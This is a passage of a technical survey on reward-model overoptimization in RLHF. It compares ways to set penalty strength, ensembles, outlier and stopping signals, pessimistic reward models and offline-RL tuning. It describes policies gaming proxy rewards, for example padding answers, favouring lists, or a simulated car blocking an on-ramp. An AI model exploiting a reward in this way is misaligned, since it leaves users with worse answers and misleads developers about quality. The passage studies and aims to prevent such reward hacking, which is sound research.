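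This quantity is called coverage, written C(π). It is 1 for the reference policy and 10 for a policy that picks evenly from a tenth of the reference policy's answers. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the reward model's average error on a policy's answers is at most ε·√C(π). With ε = 0.1, this bound is 0.1 for the reference policy and 0.32 for the second policy.

For best-of-N, the density N·u^(N−1) gives C = N²/(2N−1), which is close to N/2 when N is large. The possible error therefore grows with the square root of N. A larger N also makes a good candidate likelier, and Huang and colleagues bound the shortfall from some better policy by adding the two effects. Apart from constants and logarithms, with rewards scaled between 0 and 1, the sum is

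C*/N + ε·√N

where C* is the coverage of the better policy. It is smallest when N is about (C*/ε)^(2/3), and the shortfall is then proportional to ε^(2/3). With ε = 0.001 and C* = 1, N is about 100 and the shortfall about 0.02. They also prove that no method can guarantee a shortfall below ¼·ε·√C*, which decreases in proportion to ε itself. Best-of-N reaches that better rate only under a stricter condition, namely that the better policy makes no single answer very much likelier than the reference policy does.

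To reach the better rate in general, they penalize the χ² (chi-squared) divergence instead of the KL divergence. It averages the squared difference between π/π₀ and 1, so it penalizes a large increase in an answer's probability much more heavily. With ρ for the weight of this penalty (β in the paper), the optimal policy is

π(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · max( 0, (r(x, y) − m)/ρ )

The cutoff m is whatever value makes the probabilities add up to 1. Answers below the cutoff get zero probability, and the probability of the others grows linearly with their score, whereas under a KL penalty it grows exponentially. If scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and ρ = 0.02, the cutoff is 0.8 and the highest-scoring answers become ten times as likely as before.

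The algorithm, InferenceTimePessimism, draws N answers to estimate the cutoff. It then draws more answers and accepts each with a probability proportional to its weight. Only ρ controls the amount of caution. A larger N just brings the output closer to the target policy, so the developer can make N as large as the available compute allows.

The guarantee is tightest when ρ equals ε/√C*, the reward model's error divided by the square root of the coverage. Huang and colleagues describe the error and the coverage as "potentially unknown" and found that tuning ρ mattered for strong performance. The bound holds for any better policy, though, so a developer can choose C* according to how ambitious they want to be. Setting C* = 25 means trying to match any policy whose coverage is 25 or less. With ε = 0.1, ρ is then 0.02, as in the example above.

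A developer can estimate the remaining quantity, ε, by comparing the reward model with true scores on a sample of the reference policy's answers. An approximate value is good enough. The bound is proportional to 1 + k + 1/k, where k is the factor by which ρ differs from its ideal value, so a twofold error in ρ makes the bound 17 percent worse and a tenfold error makes it 3.7 times as large.

### A correlation between proxy and truth

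Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, start from a number that is easier to interpret: the correlation r between the proxy and the true reward over the behaviour of the reference policy. They prove that

true gain / σ_true ≥ (1/r) · [ proxy gain / σ_proxy − √( (1 − r²) · χ² ) ]

The gains are relative to the reference policy, and each σ is the standard deviation of a reward under that policy. χ² is the coverage C minus 1, calculated from occupancy measures when the system acts over several steps. The proof rescales both rewards to mean 0 and variance 1, then subtracts r times the true reward from the proxy. The remainder has variance 1 − r² under the reference policy, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits how much its average can grow as the policy moves away from the reference.

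Maximizing the right-hand side means maximizing the proxy reward minus κ·√χ², with the coefficient

κ = σ_proxy · √(1 − r²)

(The paper calls it λ.) An assumed correlation of r = 0.9 gives κ = 0.44 standard deviations of proxy reward, and r = 0.5 gives 0.87. If r is the cosine of an angle, √(1 − r²) is its sine, so the coefficient has the same geometry as the stopping rule of Karwowski and colleagues, except that the coefficient weights distances by how often the reference policy visits each state and action.

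The same bound can set N. For best-of-N on a single prompt, χ² is (N−1)²/(2N−1). If the proxy scores are normally distributed, we can calculate the guaranteed gain for each N and choose the largest:

| Assumed correlation | N with the best guarantee | Guaranteed true gain, in standard deviations | True gain at that N if proxy and truth are jointly normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | about 57 | 1.57 | 2.28 |
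| 0.95 | 16 | 0.97 | 1.68 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 0.71 | 1.34 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 0.45 | 0.93 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 0.14 | 0.42 |

The last column assumes that the proxy's errors behave like ordinary noise. True quality then keeps rising with N, and at a correlation of 0.9, best-of-100 would gain 2.26 standard deviations. A developer who stops at N = 9 gives up 0.92 standard deviations of that gain to protect against errors that may not exist.

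A modest number of ratings is enough to estimate the correlation. If 200 rated answers from the reference policy show a correlation of 0.9, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0.87 to 0.92, which puts the best N between 8 and 11. Random disagreement among raters lowers the measured correlation, which makes the setting more cautious. Laidlaw and colleagues also show that the correlation is at least 0.9 if the reward model's mean squared error is at most 10 percent of the true reward's variance.

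A sample of 200 answers will usually miss a rare, large error. Suppose the reward model overrates one answer in 10,000 by 50 standard deviations. This raises the variance of the proxy by a quarter and lowers a correlation from 0.9 to 0.80, but the sample has only a 2 percent chance of including such an answer.

### How the correlation rule performed

Laidlaw and colleagues tried χ² and KL penalties in five settings, including a traffic simulator in which a few automated cars share a road with human drivers. In the simulator, the proxy was average speed and the true reward was short commutes. Without a penalty, an automated car learned to block the on-ramp, so highway traffic flowed freely while the cars behind it waited indefinitely. The results for χ² penalties on states and actions show how much the coefficient mattered. The second column gives the correlation from which the formula would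 produce each coefficient.

| κ as a share of σ_proxy | Implied correlation | Median true reward, in thousands |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −1.85 |
| 0.5 | 0.87 | −1.38 |
| 0.2 | 0.98 | −1.15 |
| 0.1 | 0.995 | −1.35, with very large differences between runs |
| 0.05 | 0.999 | −54.35 |

The reference policy scored −2.28, and a policy trained on the true reward scored −0.93. Training with even the most cautious coefficient achieved about a third of the possible improvement, while training with a coefficient one quarter of the best one had disastrous results. A developer who is unsure of the correlation should therefore assume a low one.

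These experiments are better evidence for the penalty than for the formula. Laidlaw and colleagues tried a range of coefficients and reported the one with the highest true reward, so their results depend on the information that the formula is supposed to replace. In their language-model experiment, a large reward model served as the true reward. The reference policy scored 16.37. Training scored 9.16 without a penalty, 16.81 with the best KL penalty, and 16.94 with the best χ² penalty. The two penalties differed more in reliability. Across five runs, the χ² policies won between 52 and 54 percent of comparisons with the reference policy, while the KL policies won between 12 and 54 percent.

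The bound can also fail to guarantee any improvement when one is possible. For any correlation below 1, Laidlaw and colleagues construct a case in which some policy improves both rewards but the bound never rises above zero. A developer who followed the rule strictly would keep the reference policy and miss the improvement.

For systems that act over many steps, the penalty's effect also depends on whether it measures changes in actions alone or also in the states they lead to. In a simulation of insulin treatment, small changes in each dose added up to dangerous blood glucose levels. A KL penalty on the choice of dose did no better than the reference policy (−73.4 against −72.6, in thousands), while a χ² penalty that also covered the resulting states scored −47.6. Including states makes no difference for a chatbot that gives a single answer, but it does for most agents.

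### Heavy-tailed errors

The rules above limit coverage or the χ² divergence, or cap how much more likely any outcome can become. A limit on KL divergence gives much weaker protection when very large errors are not rare enough. Suppose the reward model's error exceeds t with probability 1/t³. Errors above 1,000 then occur once in a billion answers. A policy that gives such an answer one time in a hundred gains at least 10 points of proxy reward, but its KL divergence from the reference policy is only 0.15 nats. If the errors were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the same divergence could raise the average error by at most 0.55.

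The policy can gain the same 10 points at an even smaller divergence, 0.0003 nats, if it gives an answer with an error above a million once in 100,000 tries. *Catastrophic Goodhart* proves that when errors are heavy-tailed, some policies get as much proxy reward as we like at a KL divergence as close to zero as we like. A developer therefore can't conclude from a tiny divergence that the true objective is safe. Training will not necessarily find such a policy, and according to the paper, reward and divergence would more likely both grow.

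A χ² penalty would detect the problem, because the policy with 0.15 nats has a χ² divergence of about 100,000. The bound from Laidlaw and colleagues remains valid for heavy-tailed errors with finite variance, but a developer who estimates that variance from a sample may badly underestimate it. The cap for best-of-N also holds, but it does not guarantee that true quality improves. *Catastrophic Goodhart* shows that when errors are independent of quality and have sufficiently heavy tails, the average true quality of answers above a proxy threshold returns to that of the reference policy as the threshold rises.

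The paper also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, a Pythia-based model with 1.4 billion parameters and Starling 7B-alpha, which has 7 billion. Starling's scores for 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model were roughly normal, which suggests light tails. The smaller model's scores for random strings of tokens were also roughly normal, while Starling's scores for 30,000 random strings were ambiguous. A search for strings with extreme rewards found none worth exploiting. Using the best one 1 percent of the time would increase the KL divergence by 13.35 nats and the average reward by less than 0.03.

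These results are reassuring about those two models, but a sample of 16,000 is unlikely to include errors that occur once in a million answers. The search also covered only a tiny fraction of possible texts. Finally, the tests measured the tails of the reward, not the error, although a light-tailed reward usually means a light-tailed error.

Light tails are not sufficient either. The paper's favourable theorem also requires the errors to be independent of true quality, and together these conditions would rule out the overoptimization that Gao and colleagues observed. *Catastrophic Goodhart* attributes the difference to dependence between error and quality. In one of its examples, quality is normally distributed and the reward model misjudges only middling answers, those within one standard deviation of the average. Its errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of quality. Even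 so, the highest scores go mostly to middling answers with large errors, and true quality can't rise beyond one standard deviation however strict the selection. (The paper gives the limit as 0, but it should be 1, because the best of the middling answers need the smallest errors to reach a high score.)

### The Bakushinskii veto

Applied mathematicians have long faced a similar choice in inverse problems, where the task is to recover a cause from its measured effects, such as a sharp photograph from a blurred one. Small errors in the blurred picture can produce very large errors in the restored one, so the solver has to choose how strongly to restrain the solution. Stronger restraint reduces the amplified noise but leaves the picture blurrier.

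If we know the size of the noise, we can use the discrepancy principle to choose the restraint. We blur the restored picture again, compare it with the measured one, and pick the restraint at which the two differ by about as much as the noise. A closer match would mean fitting the noise.

In an ill-posed problem, small changes in the data can correspond to large changes in the solution. *Regularization of statistical inverse problems and the Bakushinskii veto* (2010) explains that a method for solving such a problem can't be guaranteed to approach the true solution as the noise vanishes if it uses only the data and not the noise level. This result is known as the Bakushinskii veto.

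If such a method existed, it would have to return the exact solution when the data were exact, because noise-free data are one of the cases it must handle. It would also have to return nearly that solution for any data close enough to exact. But then small changes in the data would cause only small changes in the solution, so the problem would not be ill-posed.

For a developer, the proxy reward corresponds to the noisy data and the size of its error to the noise level. Here too, a worst-case guarantee needs information from outside the data, which the angle, the failure rate, the average error and the correlation each supply. The theorem itself does not apply, because it concerns noise that shrinks to zero, and a reward model's bias towards long answers need not shrink. The earlier example of two groups of users who share a reward model but want different things is a more direct proof that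 scores alone can't determine β. Developers also have no equivalent of blurring the picture again, since a policy's proxy reward does not show how far the proxy is from the truth.

The veto excludes guarantees, but rules that ignore the noise level can still work well in practice. *Q-curve and area rules for choosing heuristic parameter in Tikhonov regularization* (2018) tested such rules on a large set of problems and found that they did about as well as the discrepancy principle with the exact noise level. Kindermann (2011), in *Convergence analysis of minimization-based noise level-free parameter choice rules*, proves that some of these rules do converge if the noise meets a certain condition. This condition replaces the assumption that the noise level is known, and it may be harder to defend for reward models. Noise in a photograph seldom looks like part of the scene, but a reward model's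 errors often correlate with features that also indicate quality, such as length.

Hämarik, Palm and Raus consider cases where the noise level is known only to within a factor of ten in either direction, and warn that the discrepancy principle and other classical rules are unstable when the level is inexact. Underestimating the noise is the dangerous mistake, as assuming too high a correlation was in the traffic simulator.

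Another way to estimate the noise level is to repeat the measurement and see how much the results vary. A developer can do something similar by training several reward models and subtracting a penalty from the reward wherever they disagree. But only noise that changes between measurements shows up this way. Reward models trained on the same raters' choices may all overrate the same padded answer, and the penalty would miss that shared error.

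## Warning signs that need no labels

When several reward models trained on the same preferences disagree about an answer, at least one of them must be wrong. A developer can detect the disagreement without asking anyone to rate the answer. Other signs include answers unlike any the reference policy normally gives, and changes in the training loss. The developer can measure each sign, but must still decide how much weight to give it and at what value to stop optimizing.

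### Turning disagreement into a control

Suppose five reward models score three answers to the same question:

| Answer | Five scores | Mean | Lowest | Mean − 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain and correct | 1.8, 1.9, 2.0, 2.1, 2.2 | 2.00 | 1.8 | 1.99 |
| Odd, overrated by one model | 1.5, 1.7, 1.8, 2.0, 5.0 | 2.40 | 1.5 | 1.54 |
| Padded, overrated by all five | 2.8, 2.9, 3.0, 3.1, 3.2 | 3.00 | 2.8 | 2.99 |

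The odd answer has a higher mean than the plain one only because one model gives it 5.0. Worst-case scoring uses the lowest of the five scores, so a single low score gives an answer a low overall score. A milder rule subtracts λ times the variance from the mean, where λ is the pessimism weight. In this example, it ranks the plain answer above the odd one only if λ is more than about 0.24.

The right λ depends on the scale of the scores. Doubling every score doubles the mean but quadruples the variance, so a developer has to halve λ to keep the same ranking. Worst-case scoring has no λ, but adding models makes it stricter. If the models' individual errors are normally distributed, the lowest of five scores falls on average 1.16 standard deviations below the value they scatter around, and the lowest of ten falls 1.54 below it.

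Disagreement can also serve as an alarm. The developer measures the variance on the reference policy's answers before training, then stops training when the variance on the policy's answers exceeds some multiple of that level. Ordinary variation between batches of answers shows how small the multiple can be without causing false alarms, but not how much disagreement to expect when the true objective peaks.

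### Five reward models against one

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* tested the first two rules and plain averaging in the kind of experiment Gao and colleagues introduced. The policy had 1.4 billion parameters and the gold model had 7 billion. Each ensemble had five proxies, with 44 million parameters each in the main runs. The proxies shared their training data and settings and differed only in the random seed, which determined the starting weights of the scoring layer and the order of the examples. Some experiments flipped 25 percent of the gold labels, because human raters disagree about that often.

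The best-of-N experiments went up to N = 12,500, or about 8.4 nats. Neither worst-case scoring nor the variance penalty showed any overoptimization, with or without flipped labels. Plain averaging did overoptimize when a quarter of the labels were wrong. At the largest N, the ensembles' gold scores exceeded the single-proxy average by up to about 30 percent with clean labels and up to about 75 percent with noisy ones. These gains overstate the benefit to a developer who can tune N, because a smaller N would also have avoided some of the single proxies' decline.

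The ensembles did less well under reinforcement learning. With no KL penalty, worst-case scoring and the variance penalty reduced overoptimization but did not remove it. Adding a small KL penalty (β = 0.01) prevented it without noticeably lowering the gold reward. A single proxy needed a penalty twenty times as large (β = 0.2), which did lower the gold reward. A much weaker KL penalty was therefore enough with an ensemble, but a developer still had to find the right value, and one tuned for a single proxy would have been far too strict.

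The team used the gold reward to make each of these choices. It picked the KL coefficient that gave each method the best final gold score, and for best-of-N it reported λ = 0.5, which had performed best. It also found that most reasonable values of λ worked about equally well and suggested that developers may not need to tune it. This is encouraging because developers could then reuse a value from someone else's experiment. But the team could only establish this with gold scores, which came from one dataset and one policy size.

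In the same experiment, when the policy optimized the plain average with clean labels, the variance among the five proxies nearly tripled during training. With noisy labels, it started much higher and rose about 2.5-fold. With noisy labels and the variance penalty (λ = 0.1), it rose only about 20 percent. A rule to stop when the variance doubles would have halted both runs that used the average, but one would need the gold curve to tell whether it would have done so before the peak or long after it. A fixed variance limit would be even harder to transfer to other setups, because label noise alone changes the starting level.

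### Errors that the whole ensemble shares

In the example at the start of this section, all three rules choose the padded answer. No value of λ changes its place above the plain answer, because the two have exactly the same variance. We can write each model's score as

score of model i = true quality + shared error + individual error of model i

The variance depends only on the last term, because the shared error raises or lowers all the scores together and cancels out when we compare them. Adding more models gives a better estimate of the individual errors but does not change the shared error.

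Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues found this problem in practice in *Helping or Herding?* (2023). They compared ensembles whose members differed only in their fine-tuning seed with ensembles whose members also differed in their seed for pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns from general text. Both did better than a single reward model, and varying the pretraining seed helped more. Neither eliminated reward hacking, because all the members made similar mistakes. For example, reward models trained to judge helpfulness all tended to favour answers formatted as lists, so the policy learned to write lists.

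The two experiments are consistent. When a gold model supplies the labels, a flaw that human raters share counts as correct, and much of the remaining error varies with the seed. Flipping labels at random doesn't change this, because the flips imitate disagreement among raters but favour no particular kind of answer, so they don't create a shared bias.

A developer can make an ensemble more varied by using different pretrained models, different data or different groups of raters. This turns some shared errors into individual ones, which the variance can reveal. The developer still has to compare the scores with something outside the ensemble to find out how much shared error is left.

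### Penalizing unfamiliar answers

Several reward models cost more to train and run than one. *From Curiosity to Caution* gives this cost, along with the remaining reward hacking, as a reason to work with a single model. Its method, called caution, trains a predictor to reproduce the values after the reward model's first ten layers, using unlabelled answers from the language model itself. It then scores each candidate as

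reward − λ · (squared error of the predictor)

The idea reverses an exploration technique that gives an agent a bonus for reaching situations its predictor gets wrong. Here, prediction error counts against an answer.

The team tested caution with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and a small open reward model. The predictor saw answers to GSM8K training questions only. The true objective was a correct final answer, on GSM8K and on two harder benchmarks: MATH-500, and BIG-Bench Hard, which covers many kinds of reasoning besides mathematics. The table gives accuracy in percent:

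| Benchmark | Reward alone, at its best N | Reward alone, N = 512 | Penalty alone, N = 512 | Both, N = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3 | 71.5 | 80.3 | 81.1 |
| MATH-500 | 11.5 | 8.5 | 11.9 | 10.1 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 17.3 | 1.7 | 22.1 | 11.0 |

On GSM8K, caution reached 81.1 percent at N = 512, against 71.5 percent for ordinary best-of-N. The advantage shrinks to 1.8 points if ordinary best-of-N stops at its best N, which a developer could find with enough true scores and a method such as HedgeTune. For a developer without true scores, the comparison at N = 512 is fairer, and there caution prevented most of the damage.

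On the other two benchmarks, the penalty worked better alone than combined with the reward. On BIG-Bench Hard, choosing the most typical answer and ignoring the reward score was twice as accurate as combining the two. The reward model was so unreliable there that giving its score any weight lowered accuracy. A developer who had tuned λ on GSM8K and kept that value would have lost half the available accuracy.

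The paper also compares values of λ on GSM8K. It writes the rule as a reward minus λ times an error, but in this comparison a λ of 1 removes the reward score altogether, so the values are mixing weights. If the penalty has weight m and the reward has weight 1 − m, the pessimism weight in the sense used here is m/(1 − m). The team had scaled both the reward and the error to a variance of 1.

| Share of the penalty (m) | Pessimism weight (λ) | Accuracy at the best N | Accuracy at N = 512 |
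|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 78.9 | 71.2 |
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 79.5 | 72.5 |
| 0.4 | 0.67 | 80.3 | 76.0 |
| 0.6 | 1.5 | 81.5 | 80.2 |
| 0.8 | 4 | 82.1 | 81.0 |
| 1 | Reward ignored | 81.3 | 79.8 |

The best setting penalizes prediction error heavily. At λ = 4, an answer whose prediction error is one standard deviation larger than another's needs a reward four standard deviations higher to be chosen. The paper calls the method fairly robust because shares of 0.6 and 0.8 give similar results, but a developer who started cautiously at 0.2 would have gained little more than a point. The appendix gives the share as 0.2 in its text and 0.8 in its list of settings, but only 0.8 fits the main result of 81.1 percent accuracy.

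Every row of this table comes from comparing selected answers with the answer key. According to the paper, the best weight will vary by task, with a larger one needed where the reward model is less reliable. That advice is sound, but following it requires knowing how reliable the reward model is, which the developer doesn't know.

True accuracy also guided the design of the predictor. A developer could instead choose the predictor that best reproduces the reward model's features, which needs no labels, but this would have given worse results. The most accurate predictors, with an average error of 0.127, led to final accuracies of 78.4 and 80.2 percent, while simpler ones with errors between 0.24 and 0.28 led to between 81.3 and 82.2 percent. A predictor that is too accurate also reproduces the features of strange answers, so its error no longer distinguishes them from ordinary ones. Using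 random features as the target, as the original exploration technique does, gave at most 74.9 percent at N = 512.

Part of caution's benefit probably comes from formatting. In one example, the reward model ranked a long, wrong solution first out of 1,000, and the penalty moved it down to 996th. In another, the penalty moved a short, correct solution in the required format from 976th to first. The predictor had learned what an ordinary GSM8K solution looks like, including how it presents the final number. The penalty helps when the reward model scores elaborate answers that ignore the instructions highly, but a wrong solution in the usual format would look just as familiar to the predictor as a correct one.

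The paper's theorem also assumes that true quality depends only on familiar features and that the reward model is exactly right about those, so all of its errors come from unfamiliar ones. Caution then beats ordinary best-of-N if λ is proportional to how strongly the reward model responds to the unfamiliar features. A bias towards padding violates the assumption.

### Outliers inside the reward model

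In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) look for unusual answers inside InfoRM, a reward model built to make them stand out. InfoRM compresses each answer into a list of 128 or 256 numbers before scoring it. Training favours lists that predict the raters' choices and penalizes any other information about the answer. A compression weight sets the balance between these two aims.

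The team's earlier paper, *InfoRM* (2024), introduced a cluster index as a warning sign. To calculate it, a developer clusters the optimized policy's answers by their lists of numbers, multiplies the size of each cluster by the distance from its centre to the nearest reference answer, and adds up the products. The index rises when many answers gather far from anything the reference policy writes. It also roughly doubles when the number of answers doubles, so the developer can watch for a sudden jump but has no fixed value to compare the index with.

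The 2025 paper replaces the index with the share of answers that count as outliers. For an answer with the list of numbers s, it calculates the squared Mahalanobis distance

D² = (s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ)

where μ is the average list for the reference policy's answers and Σ is their covariance matrix. This distance measures each direction in units of the reference answers' own spread, so a small step in a direction where they hardly vary counts for a lot. If the reference answers are normally distributed and the list has 128 numbers, D² averages 128 and exceeds about 168 for only 1 percent of them. Miao and colleagues flag answers beyond this 1 percent limit. They remove extreme reference answers first so that the rest look closer to normal, which may push the rate of false alarms somewhat above 1 percent.

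Tests of this warning sign covered four language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and 15 datasets. The share of outliers stayed low early in training and then rose sharply. To check whether the outliers were hacked answers, GPT-4 was used to label answers that were severely repetitive, needlessly cautious or off topic. In the InfoRM model, the labelled answers lay far from the reference answers, while the optimized model's other answers stayed close. In an ordinary reward model, the outliers did not reliably match GPT-4's labels. A developer who wants this warning sign therefore has to train an InfoRM model, at least as a monitor.

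Those labels cover obvious failures. An answer with two unnecessary paragraphs, or a confident, well-written error, meets none of GPT-4's three criteria, so the experiments don't show whether it would be an outlier.

Miao and colleagues then used the share of outliers to choose settings. When the compression weight was below 0.1, the share rose sharply late in training, and at 0.1 or above it stayed low. They found the same threshold for γ in a penalty that subtracts γ times the distance D from the reward. They recommend 0.1 in both cases, reasoning that the weakest setting that keeps outliers rare leaves the policy the most room to improve. When GPT-4 compared the trained models with the reference policy, 0.1 also gave the highest win rates.

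This experiment comes closest in this section to choosing a setting without labels. The rule uses only the share of outliers and a preference for the least restraint, and evaluation by a judge model that the rule did not use supported the choice. But the candidate values were a factor of ten apart, so that support is coarse. GPT-4 had also supplied the evidence that outliers are hacked answers, so the test would miss any failure that GPT-4 does not detect. And for its comparison runs, the team picked the KL coefficient that gave the best results out of eight values, so the experiment as a whole still depended on an evaluation signal.

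The reward after the distance penalty can also be interpreted as a worst-case estimate. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of the numbers in the list, and the true weights differ from the learned ones by at most some assumed amount. The lowest possible true reward is then the learned reward minus that amount times D. The amount corresponds to γ, so γ is one more assumption about how wrong the proxy is, and the outlier rule is a way to choose it by observation.

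Stopping an ordinary RLHF run when the share of outliers indicated hacking gave higher GPT-4 win rates than either letting it continue or adding a KL penalty. Miao and colleagues don't state the share at which they stopped. The 1 percent limit determines only whether a single answer counts as unusual. In a batch of 1,000 reference answers, about 10 would exceed it by chance, and more than 20 would be very unlikely. A developer could therefore detect quite a small shift away from the reference policy. But an improving policy should also shift, so the developer needs other evidence to judge how large a shift is too large.

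### Stopping when the training loss levels off

The training loss is even easier to obtain, since every run records it. People often stop training once it levels off because they expect little benefit from continuing. *EvalStop* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared this practice with other stopping rules in a simulation of a cloud service that fine-tunes models for many customers. Most of the 200 jobs in each main simulation were RLHF runs. In about 60 percent of these runs, the evaluation score peaked between 55 and 75 percent of the way through and then fell, while in the rest it rose to the end.

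The loss rule, which stopped a run when the loss had improved by less than 2 percent over three checkpoints, gave almost no information about which runs were hacking. It caught 38.3 percent of the hacking runs and stopped 24.7 percent of the healthy ones, a group that seems to include other kinds of fine-tuning. Of the runs it stopped, 57.0 percent were hacking, compared with 57.1 percent for a rule that stopped every RLHF run at a fixed point. When Zhang and colleagues changed the proportion of hacking runs to 20, 40 or 80 percent, the share of hacking runs among those the loss rule stopped was 21.8, 37.9 and 75.8 percent, respectively.

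The design of the simulation largely determined this result. Zhang and colleagues made the loss level off between 50 and 70 percent of the way through both kinds of run, so its timing could not distinguish them. The figures show what follows if loss curves look alike in good and bad runs, but they don't establish that real curves do. Rafailov's experiments with direct preference methods are better evidence on that point, because the loss of real models had no clear relation to their win rates. Zhang and colleagues say the main validation still missing is a test on real training records.

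The paper's own detector, EvalStop, performs far better, but it needs an evaluation signal. It stops a run after the evaluation score falls twice in a row and keeps the best checkpoint. In the main simulation, it caught 99.3 percent of the hacking runs, and 98.3 percent of the runs it stopped were hacking. Since the simulation defines a hacking run as one whose evaluation score peaks and then falls, these figures measure how reliably the rule detects that pattern despite noise. They don't cover cases where the evaluation shares the proxy's errors and its score keeps rising.

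Even this rule has settings that depend on knowing the truth. Stopping after one fall ended 127 runs on average, although only about 90 were hacking. Waiting for two falls ended 93, and waiting for four ended 2, because a run evaluated at every 15 percent of its length seldom has four evaluations left after the peak. Two is the right number for this simulated mix of noise, peak positions and evaluation intervals. When the score fell by between 0.1 and 0.3 after its peak, the rule caught 88.9 percent of the hacking runs with evaluation noise of 0.05 and 69.6 percent with noise of 0.12.

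### Reward models trained to be pessimistic

The methods so far leave the reward model's scores as they are and add a penalty or an alarm. Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, change the scores themselves, so that a policy can maximize them without a KL penalty. Their method, PET, starts from an ordinary reward model and fine-tunes it to minimize

(average score of best-of-n answers − average score of reference answers) + w · (prediction loss on the preference data)

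At each step, the algorithm draws n answers per prompt, picks the one with the highest current score, and adjusts the reward model to lower that answer's score relative to a reference answer. The prediction loss limits this adjustment by penalizing the reward model for mispredicting the raters' choices. A larger weight w (β in the paper) gives the preference data more influence and makes the reward model less pessimistic.

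If the data contain no comparisons involving a certain kind of answer, the reward model can lower the score of such answers without increasing its prediction loss. It will do so until best-of-n no longer picks them. This removes errors that arise where comparisons are missing, including the rare, abnormally high scores that a search over many answers tends to find.

A bias in the data is harder to remove. Suppose that raters preferred a padded answer to a terse one in 70 percent of comparisons, that best-of-n picks the padded answer, and that the terse one is the reference. Write g for the gap between their scores, and P(g) = 1/(1 + e^(−g)) for the share of raters that the reward model predicts will choose the padded answer. Setting the slope of the objective to zero, with the prediction loss averaged over comparisons, gives

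P(g) = 0.7 − 1/w

With w = 10 the model still predicts that 60 percent of raters will prefer the padded answer, so padding still earns a higher score. The gap closes only when w falls to 5. At that weight, the method would also erase any real difference in quality that raters had recognized in 70 percent of comparisons, because a preference for quality and a preference for padding look the same in the data.

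On a standard set of Reddit posts, PET raised the win rate of best-of-n summaries against human-written ones from 32.0 to 39.2 percent. Xu and colleagues also trained a policy on the pessimistic reward using PPO with no KL penalty. The policy moved far from the reference policy but still performed about as well as or better than several established methods, including DPO and a variant with a χ² penalty. In a second experiment, on film reviews with a known true reward, it scored well above the comparison methods.

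A developer who removes β must still choose how strongly to restrain optimization. The algorithm takes w and n as inputs, and the prediction loss can't determine w because it is lowest with no pessimism. The developer would have to compare finished policies by some other measure, such as the win rates that Xu and colleagues report. They guarantee results comparable to those of any other reward model only for best-of-n sampling, and only if the preference data cover the answers that the other model would select. PPO can search further than best-of-n did during fine-tuning and reach answers whose scores PET never lowered. The Reddit and film-review experiments suggest that this did little harm there, but a developer who drops the KL penalty on a new task can't confirm without labels that the same is true.

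## Offline reinforcement learning as a test of tuning without the truth

Researchers in offline reinforcement learning met this problem early because they cannot measure the true objective before deployment. They train a policy on a log of past decisions, such as driving records or hospital data, and may not run it in the real environment until it is finished. Each log entry gives a state, the action taken, the reward received and the next state. The true objective is the policy's return, the total reward it would earn in the real environment.

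An offline algorithm can only estimate a policy's return from logged data. If it trains a policy to maximize that estimate, the policy moves towards actions that are rare in the log, where the estimate is often too high. Nearly all offline algorithms therefore have a setting for conservatism. In some, it controls how closely the policy imitates the logged actions. Others subtract λ times the estimated uncertainty from the predicted return. *User-Interactive Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Swazinna, Udluft and Runkler, 2022) calls closeness to the policy that generated the log the most important setting in these algorithms.

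### How papers break the offline rule

The simplest way to choose the setting is to train one policy for each value, run them all in the environment and keep the best. *Hyperparameter Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Paine, Paduraru et al., 2020) points out that this breaks the offline assumption and defeats the purpose of the field. Many papers have done it anyway. *Conservative Bayesian Model-Based Value Expansion for Offline Policy Optimization* (Jeong, Wang et al., 2022) reports tuning λ on online returns because earlier work had done so, and calls for a standard procedure. On a simulated benchmark, an extra trial takes only computing time, but a hospital could not test dozens of unproven policies on patients. Results tuned this way therefore have the hidden dependence on the truth described in the section on leakage.

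A developer can settle some choices using only the log. Many algorithms learn a model that predicts the next state, and the developer can check its predictions against log entries held back from training. Swazinna and colleagues note that a policy can't be checked this way, because the log doesn't record what would have happened after actions other than the ones taken.

### Fitted Q evaluation

A developer can still try to estimate each policy's return from the log. Fitted Q evaluation (FQE) does this by learning a function Q(s, a), the total reward to expect after taking action a in state s and following the policy π from then on. It works as follows:

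1. Start with arbitrary values for Q.
2. For every logged step with reward r and next state s′, compute the target r + γ·Q(s′, π(s′)). This is the recorded reward plus the current estimate of what π would earn afterwards. The factor γ, slightly below 1, gives later rewards less weight.
3. Fit a new Q to these targets by ordinary supervised learning.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times.
5. Average Q(s₀, π(s₀)) over the starting states in the log.

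The developer repeats the procedure for each policy and ranks the policies by the final average.

Errors enter at step 2 when π chooses an action that the log lacks. Suppose a robot earns 1 point for walking from A to B and another for walking on from B, and the log contains only walking. Ignoring γ, FQE correctly estimates a return of 2 for a policy that always walks. A second policy walks to B and then jumps. The log has no jumps, so the fitted function has to extrapolate. If it predicts 5 points for the jump, the second policy's estimated return is 6 and it ranks first, even if the robot would fall over and earn nothing more.

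### How well offline rankings worked

Paine and colleagues trained 256 policies on each of their simulated control tasks, varying the algorithm, network size, learning rate and length of training. They ran every policy for 100 episodes to find its actual return. The three algorithms differed in how closely they followed the logged actions. Behaviour cloning imitates them. Critic regularized regression (CRR) also imitates them but favours those with high estimated value. D4PG maximizes estimated value without favouring actions in the log.

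The value estimates produced during training were too high on every task, and most inflated for D4PG. On tasks with a simulated humanoid, D4PG's policies had the highest estimates but performed the worst. Re-estimating the values with FQE reduced the inflation considerably, although FQE used the same log and the same update rule. This is probably because FQE keeps the policy fixed, whereas training keeps moving the policy towards actions whose values are currently overestimated.

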